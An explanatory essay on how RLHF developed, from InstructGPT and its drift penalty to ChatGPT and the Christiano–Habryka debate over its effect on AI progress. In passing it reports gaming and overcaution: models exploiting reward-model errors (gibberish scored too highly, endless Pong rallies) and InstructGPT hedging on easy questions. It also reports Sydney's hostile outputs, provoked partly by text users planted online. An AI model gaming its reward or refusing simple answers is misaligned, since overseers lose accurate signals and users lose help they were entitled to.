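Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 to do what a written request asks. They called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and took most of the requests from what OpenAI's customers had typed. The training had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
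2. Contractors ranked the models' answers to a larger set of requests, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict their preferences.
3. The model from the first step answered about 31,000 requests, and RL adjusted it to earn more predicted reward. The algorithm was PPO, a descendant of the one that trained the 2017 robots.

Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent if GPT-3 received worked examples first. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the request, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

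The improvement also took little extra computation. Training the largest InstructGPT by RL took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, 1.6 percent of the 3,640 used in GPT-3's original training. This comparison leaves out the contractors' pay. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that work on aligning existing models was, at that time, a better investment than training larger ones.

InstructGPT also followed instructions in languages other than English and answered questions about computer code, although its training included very few examples of either. This matters for oversight because it is impractical to have people judge a model on every task it will perform. But InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. It sometimes answered an easy question by saying that there was no single answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because they had told the contractors judging its answers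 to reward humility.

### What changed between 2017 and 2022

| | 2017 system | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| What people compare | Two clips of behaviour, one to two seconds each | Four to nine written answers to one request |
| Where the policy starts | Random settings | GPT-3, after imitating contractors' answers |
| When people give feedback | Throughout training | Mostly before RL begins |
| What limits errors in the reward model | New comparisons | A penalty for drifting from the starting model |
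| How researchers check the result | The true score, in most tasks | People's preferences and public language tests |

The reward model works in much the same way in both systems, although InstructGPT's published formula leaves out the 2017 allowance for random answers.

Several of the changes made the method more useful. Rankings give more pairs to compare for each request a contractor reads, and starting from GPT-3 means people have less to teach. But the first step requires people who can write good answers, whereas Christiano and colleagues had wanted to teach behaviour that nobody could demonstrate. RL can still take the model beyond those answers.

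Judging single answers also hid their consequences from the contractors. An Atari agent had to learn which of its earlier moves led to an explosion a second later. InstructGPT's episode ends once it has answered a request and received a reward. If a user follows bad advice and loses money a week later, the reward model receives no information about the loss. Christiano had wanted people to judge actions by their expected consequences, but the contractors had to guess those from the text.

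The change in timing also removed a more specific safeguard. In 2017, collecting every comparison at the start led to endless rallies in Pong, and collecting new comparisons fixed this. Ouyang and colleagues say that developers can repeat the second and third steps indefinitely, but most of their own comparisons used answers from models that had not yet gone through RL. The contractors therefore saw relatively little of the behaviour that RL produced.

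Not every developer made this change. Anthropic, which Amodei, Brown and other former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, trained an assistant by RLHF at about the same time. People compared its answers for helpfulness in some conversations and for harm in others. Anthropic's paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), describes collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the models about once a week. This regular updating made the assistant more like the 2017 system than InstructGPT was.

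### The penalty for drifting

InstructGPT relied more on the penalty that Ziegler and colleagues had used with GPT-2. The model is trained to maximise

r − β × ln(π / ρ)

where r is again the predicted reward, π and ρ are the answer's probabilities now and before RL, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In InstructGPT, ρ comes from the model that imitated the contractors.

The system applies the penalty to each token (a word or part of a word) and adds up the penalties over the answer. If training doubles the probability of each of ten tokens, the whole answer becomes 1,024 times as likely, and the total penalty is 10 × ln 2 × β, or about 6.9β.

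If training worked perfectly, the final probability of each answer would be proportional to

ρ × exp(r / β)

so RL would reweight the answers that the starting model already gives. Suppose the starting model gives answer A 90 percent of the time and answer B 10 percent, and B's reward is higher by 1. With β at 0.5, B's weight grows by a factor of exp(2), or 7.4, and the model ends up choosing B 45 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the model almost always chooses B.

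Suppose a third answer has the same reward as B but a starting probability of one in a million. With β at 0.5, its final probability is still only a few in a million. This is useful if the answer is gibberish that the reward model scores too highly, but a drawback if the answer is excellent.

The 2017 agents could not have used this penalty in the same form, because their starting behaviour was random and not worth preserving. A random policy almost never produces a backflip, so a strong penalty for departing from it would have prevented the robot from learning one. In Pong, the same penalty would have prevented the endless rallies, mainly because the agent would not have learned to play well enough to sustain one.

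The penalty therefore only partly replaces continued feedback. It limits how far a model can exploit an error in the reward model, but unlike a new human comparison, it cannot reveal or correct the error.

Ouyang and colleagues found that RL also made the model worse at some public language tests. They recovered most of the loss by mixing in more training on ordinary text, which worked better than raising β. They wanted to avoid an "alignment tax", their term for abilities or money a developer gives up to make a model behave well, because developers might refuse to accept one. This was a commercial concern, but Christiano's January 2017 plan had also included the requirement to avoid such losses.

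### ChatGPT and later training

Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that it grew out of WebGPT, a model that searched the web and wrote answers with citations. People often ask follow-up questions, so his team made the next version conversational. They built it on GPT-3.5, a newer model that had finished training in early 2022, and eventually combined the conversations with data of the kind used for InstructGPT. Contractors also found the conversational format easier, because most people have some idea of how a helpful robot should talk, while "complete this text in a helpful way" confused them.

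WebGPT's judges often knew nothing about the subject of a question, so they checked the answers against the cited sources. Schulman says they would have found this really hard without the citations. A single comparison might take half an hour. His team also collected separate ratings for qualities such as accuracy and coherence, but these hardly improved the training, which ended up using one bit of information from each comparison.

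OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By 2025 and 2026, human comparisons were one of several sources of reward, alongside others such as AI judges. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation published by Anthropic, the company's founders describe writing a list of principles and having a language model compare its own behaviour with them. For mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer or run the code, so developers can train on correctness directly. Human comparisons remain useful for qualities that are harder to check, such as tone or good advice. Developers also use them to train some AI judges, including the simulated judge in Google DeepMind's 2026 study of efficient feedback.

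### Habryka's ten billion dollars

Christiano published his defence of RLHF research in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out. He was responding to the charge that the research had brought dangerous systems closer by making AI profitable. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, since training by imitation worked nearly as well, and that the more important it became, the more certain it was that somebody else would develop it.

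Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, was "very confused" by this. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value, and guessed that these effects were equivalent to investing about $10 billion in making AI more capable. He attributed most of that impact to RLHF. He had argued for two years that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling language models, and remembered Christiano doubting it, but said he might be misremembering.

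Habryka also denied that the work was bound to happen soon. He said Anthropic was the only laboratory focused on capabilities that had built its own RLHF system, and many of its staff came from OpenAI. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years. The longer gap helps his argument, because competitors had more time to build something similar and did not release it.

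Christiano thought the chat interface and easy public access mattered much more than RLHF. People had not noticed how far language models had advanced since GPT-3 until ChatGPT came out. He argued that they would have noticed before long anyway, probably by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

Habryka overstated RLHF's contribution when he called it the only substantial difference, because GPT-3.5 was a better model than GPT-3. It is harder to say how good a chatbot OpenAI could have made from GPT-3.5 without RLHF.

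### Would imitation have been enough?

Christiano pointed to two OpenAI models. Text-davinci-002 had learned by supervised training, in which a model copies chosen examples, and text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, had learned by RLHF. Christiano had seen direct comparisons suggesting a real but modest difference between the two.

Other users disagreed about this. One, who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year, noticed the biggest improvement between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. Another had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in a few small Turing tests, and on ChatGPT's first day thought it was clearly better at dialogue.

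The comparison between the two models is weaker evidence for imitation than it seems. According to an OpenAI index that one commenter cited, text-davinci-002 learned by copying the model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, so its training already used human judgments of a model's behaviour. The two models may also have learned from different data. Both were built on a newer base model than the original GPT-3, which may explain the improvement the daily user noticed. At most, the comparison suggests RL added a little to another method based on human ratings.

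InstructGPT is a better test because Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of the same model with and without RL. Training GPT-3 to imitate contractors' answers made it much better, and RL on the rankings then made it significantly better again. The 2020 work on summaries found a larger gap between imitation and RL, but its imitation model copied ordinary Reddit users, whereas Christiano was thinking of good dialogues written for the purpose.

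Schulman's answer falls between the two positions. Asked whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3.5, he said that one round of training on human-written examples would not have been enough. Several rounds of people editing the model's own outputs could have come "pretty close", though this would have taken real work. So Christiano was probably right that OpenAI could have built a successful chatbot without RL, but the company would still have needed people to correct the model's outputs, which is also a form of human feedback.

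### Bing's chatbot

In February 2023, Microsoft released a Bing search chatbot known by its internal name, Sydney, which soon became notorious for hostile conversations. Habryka took this as new evidence. The writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the next best method had produced a chatbot too erratic to sell. He predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it.

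This evidence depends on a guess about how Sydney was trained. One commenter objected that Microsoft seemed to have done the supervised training badly, because Sydney repeated itself much more than text-davinci-002 or Google's LaMDA, neither of which used RLHF. Sydney also read web pages during conversations, and some users planted text online to provoke it. Most tests of text-davinci-002 and 003 involved nothing similar.

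According to Schulman, his colleagues trained early versions of GPT-4 in 2022 with the methods behind InstructGPT, including RL. He recalls that these versions were sometimes amazing but also made things up and occasionally gave "pretty unhinged outputs". Unhinged behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot's developers left out RLHF.

One commenter plausibly suggested that RLHF improves a model's good answers only modestly but does more to reduce how often it gives terrible ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot under its own name cares a great deal about terrible answers. If this is right, Christiano could have seen only modest improvements in ordinary use even though RLHF removed an obstacle to selling the product. Nobody in the exchange had measurements to test this.

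### Who else would have built it

Christiano was confident that others, such as Schulman, would have used RL on language models. He described Schulman as an RL researcher who turned to language models because of GPT-3's success and would have built RLHF or something equally good. Habryka thought Schulman was partly motivated by safety and would have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it helped commercialisation.

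Schulman's interviews support Christiano's account of the motive. He told TalkRL that GPT-3 amazed him and that he saw making language models useful as the next frontier. He also knew from RL that outside a simulator, the reward function usually has to come from people. But he was at OpenAI, where colleagues had been training language models on human feedback since 2018, and he says WebGPT adapted its method from earlier work on human preferences. His case shows that a researcher interested in usefulness would want RLHF, but not how long he would have taken to develop it without those colleagues.

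Habryka asked for examples from organisations that Christiano had not influenced. In the same interview, Schulman mentions Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot whose developers trained reward models on people's judgments of whether it followed each of a set of rules. Sparrow contradicts the claim that only Anthropic had followed OpenAI, but it was hardly independent, because DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper and Irving had moved to DeepMind after starting OpenAI's language work.

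The earlier research that Ouyang and colleagues cite includes better examples. Between 2016 and 2019, various researchers used human feedback as a reward for translation, dialogue and other language tasks. This work and Deep TAMER, which extended live ratings to more complex agents in 2017, make it likely that somebody would have applied the idea to large language models, but they don't show when. Christiano insists that the date matters. When another commenter argued that inevitable work must have had no effect either way, he replied that the main effect of most science and engineering is to get things done sooner.

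### From dollars to weeks

Habryka and Christiano disagreed about money partly because they defined investment differently. Habryka counted all spending on AI, including spending inside large companies, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. Christiano had assumed a narrower definition. Under Habryka's, he was happy to accept an increase of $10 billion, since that would be only 2 to 5 percent of the total.

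He guessed that an increase of this size would bring AGI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only one year. For the release of ChatGPT as a whole, he guessed one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks. Habryka thought that money attracted by ChatGPT would go perhaps three to five times more directly towards AGI than most spending on AI, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies much more than that.

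Christiano's best-known estimate is that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on early language models as well as RLHF, sped up AI by a few days. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period, and 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which by his figures comes to between four and eight weeks. That is about ten times as long, but it covers RLHF as a whole, and Christiano was only one of many people who developed it.

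All these figures are guesses, and Christiano calls his own wild guesses. A total in weeks also leaves out Habryka's main worry, the number of new competitors. With both Google and Microsoft committed to AI, he expected regulation to become harder and the leading developers to become less careful. Christiano agreed that more people entering the field might matter more than the change in dates.

Christiano also doubted that slower progress would have helped much. He thought that if developers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and spending would have risen more abruptly once they realized what the models could do. He expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones, so he would rather reach that point gradually than late and suddenly. His argument is reasonable if those researchers will have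 enough time, but it is less persuasive to anyone who thinks they will need every additional month.

### Scaling models so that feedback would work

Anthropic's founders have since given a different account of how RLHF may have sped up AI. One of them, apparently Amodei, recalls that "the whole reason for scaling these models up" was that smaller models weren't smart enough for RLHF. The founders worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and Amodei and Brown also co-wrote the 2017 paper. On this account, the wish to train language models on human feedback helped lead to the development of large models years before ChatGPT.

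This recollection supports the critics' case, possibly more than the argument about ChatGPT does. Habryka himself thought that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT. If RLHF was a serious reason for building GPT-3, an estimate of RLHF's effect based on how much it improved a chatbot leaves out a large part of that effect.

"The whole reason" is probably too strong. In the same conversation, the founders say they also studied scaling because they thought forecasts of AI progress would make people take safety seriously. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that his group at OpenAI believed more strongly than most colleagues that adding computing power would keep improving the models, almost without end. That gave them a reason to build larger models apart from training them on human feedback. The founders were also speaking in hindsight, at a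 company that sells large models and presents scaling as part of its safety work.

Christiano's replies to Habryka are compatible with this criticism. He thought the best argument that the work did harm was that safety-minded researchers had helped train language models, and he considered RLHF itself less important. He also rejected a commenter's claim that GPT had begun as a safety project. Google researchers introduced the transformer, and Radford first trained one to predict text at OpenAI, for reasons unrelated to alignment. This account of how GPT began does not conflict with the founders' explanation of why they later made it so much larger.

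Christiano had expected debate and splitting up hard questions to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He says he underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100, and he considers this the most compelling argument against the value of his early work. Most of the research meant to follow RLHF did not work well with GPT-3, so he could have waited for others to develop the method and spent those years on approaches that suited smaller models.
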